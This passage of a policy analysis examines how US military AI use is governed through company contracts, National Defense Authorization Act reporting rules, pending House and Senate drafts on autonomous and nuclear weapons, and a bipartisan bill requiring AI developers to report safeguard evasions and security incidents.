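Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies. The public takes no part in writing these agreements, they bind only the companies that sign them, and the parties can change them at any time. Her example is OpenAI's amendment after the public backlash, when its chief executive announced on social media new terms for military surveillance. She adds that the administration is cutting back the ordinary purchasing rules, so even more depends on what each company negotiates.

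The developers' game supports her argument. If one company's contract forbids some work, the agency may just take that work to another company, whereas a statute would bind the agency whichever model it used.

The main reply is that contracts can take effect before Congress acts. OpenAI changed its agreement within days, while the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, finished in June, had not passed the full Senate by mid-October. Some members of Congress also see purchasing as a way to move faster. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would use the Pentagon's buying power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes wider AI regulation.

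But the speed of regulation by contract helps whoever controls the contract. The January memo and GSA's first draft were also regulation by contract, meant to remove suppliers' limits across an industry without a vote in Congress.

Contracts are more useful as a trial for legislation. If the Pentagon worked for a year under OpenAI's ban on using purchased data to monitor Americans, and no important mission suffered, it would be harder to argue that a statutory ban was unworkable. But Congress would have to see the contract and the results, and the Pentagon has been reluctant to show lawmakers even the terms.

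### What Congress has passed and proposed

So far Congress has mostly used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, to get information from the Pentagon about autonomous weapons instead of restricting them. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the requirements. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. The committees should therefore find out if the Pentagon loosens the directive, though the public may not.

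The 2026 act also requires a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A secret targeting tool with 40 users could therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

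The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. By 15 October, the full House of Representatives had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits.

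The House's draft, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. Those procedures would make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, but the draft would let the Pentagon set most of the limits itself.

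The Senate committee's draft sets more of the limits itself. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and would also require fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control and a central record of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft does not mention the directive's existing waivers, so it is unclear whether they would survive.

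The Senate committee's text would clearly prohibit anyone from using AI or autonomous systems for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Gillibrand would forbid. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill, still a proposal in October, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report who can access their models' weights, past evasions of safeguards, and "concerning" behaviour by their models. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. These reports might reduce the Pentagon's fear of a hidden change to a model. But the information would go only from the developer to the Pentagon, so a developer that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model would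 learn nothing new.

### How a statute changes "lawful use"

If Congress forbade agencies to analyse purchased data about Americans without a court order, the daily search for visitors to a Tulsa mosque would need a judge's approval. An all-lawful-uses clause normally follows the law as it changes, so the limit would apply to every contract with such a clause without renegotiation. The agency could not avoid it by changing supplier or building its own software.

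In the developers' game, neither company could win business by permitting the unapproved searches, because the agency could not lawfully run them with either model. Both could keep the limit and earn 5. A filter that blocked only illegal searches would no longer conflict with a promise to allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon would also find it much harder to call a supplier a security risk for insisting on something Congress had required.

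The Senate's nuclear prohibition would work this way, but its rules on autonomous weapons would not turn Anthropic's limit into law. The Senate text would allow the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic objects to, if people could supervise them and intervene. One officer watching 50 drones that picked their own targets might meet that condition. The statute could also weaken the case for a stricter private limit, because once Congress had considered such weapons and allowed them, a developer could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up.

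A vague statute would also leave much of the decision with the agency. The Senate draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon would still be the first to interpret. But the Pentagon could not delete the phrase by memo, and congressional committees and the inspector general could investigate a breach without waiting for a developer to discover it.

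Because technology changes quickly, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons might expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. This would guard against obsolete rules, but if Congress let a useful limit lapse, developers would face the same incentives as before the law. A developer that wants the limit to last longer should therefore also keep it in its own contract.
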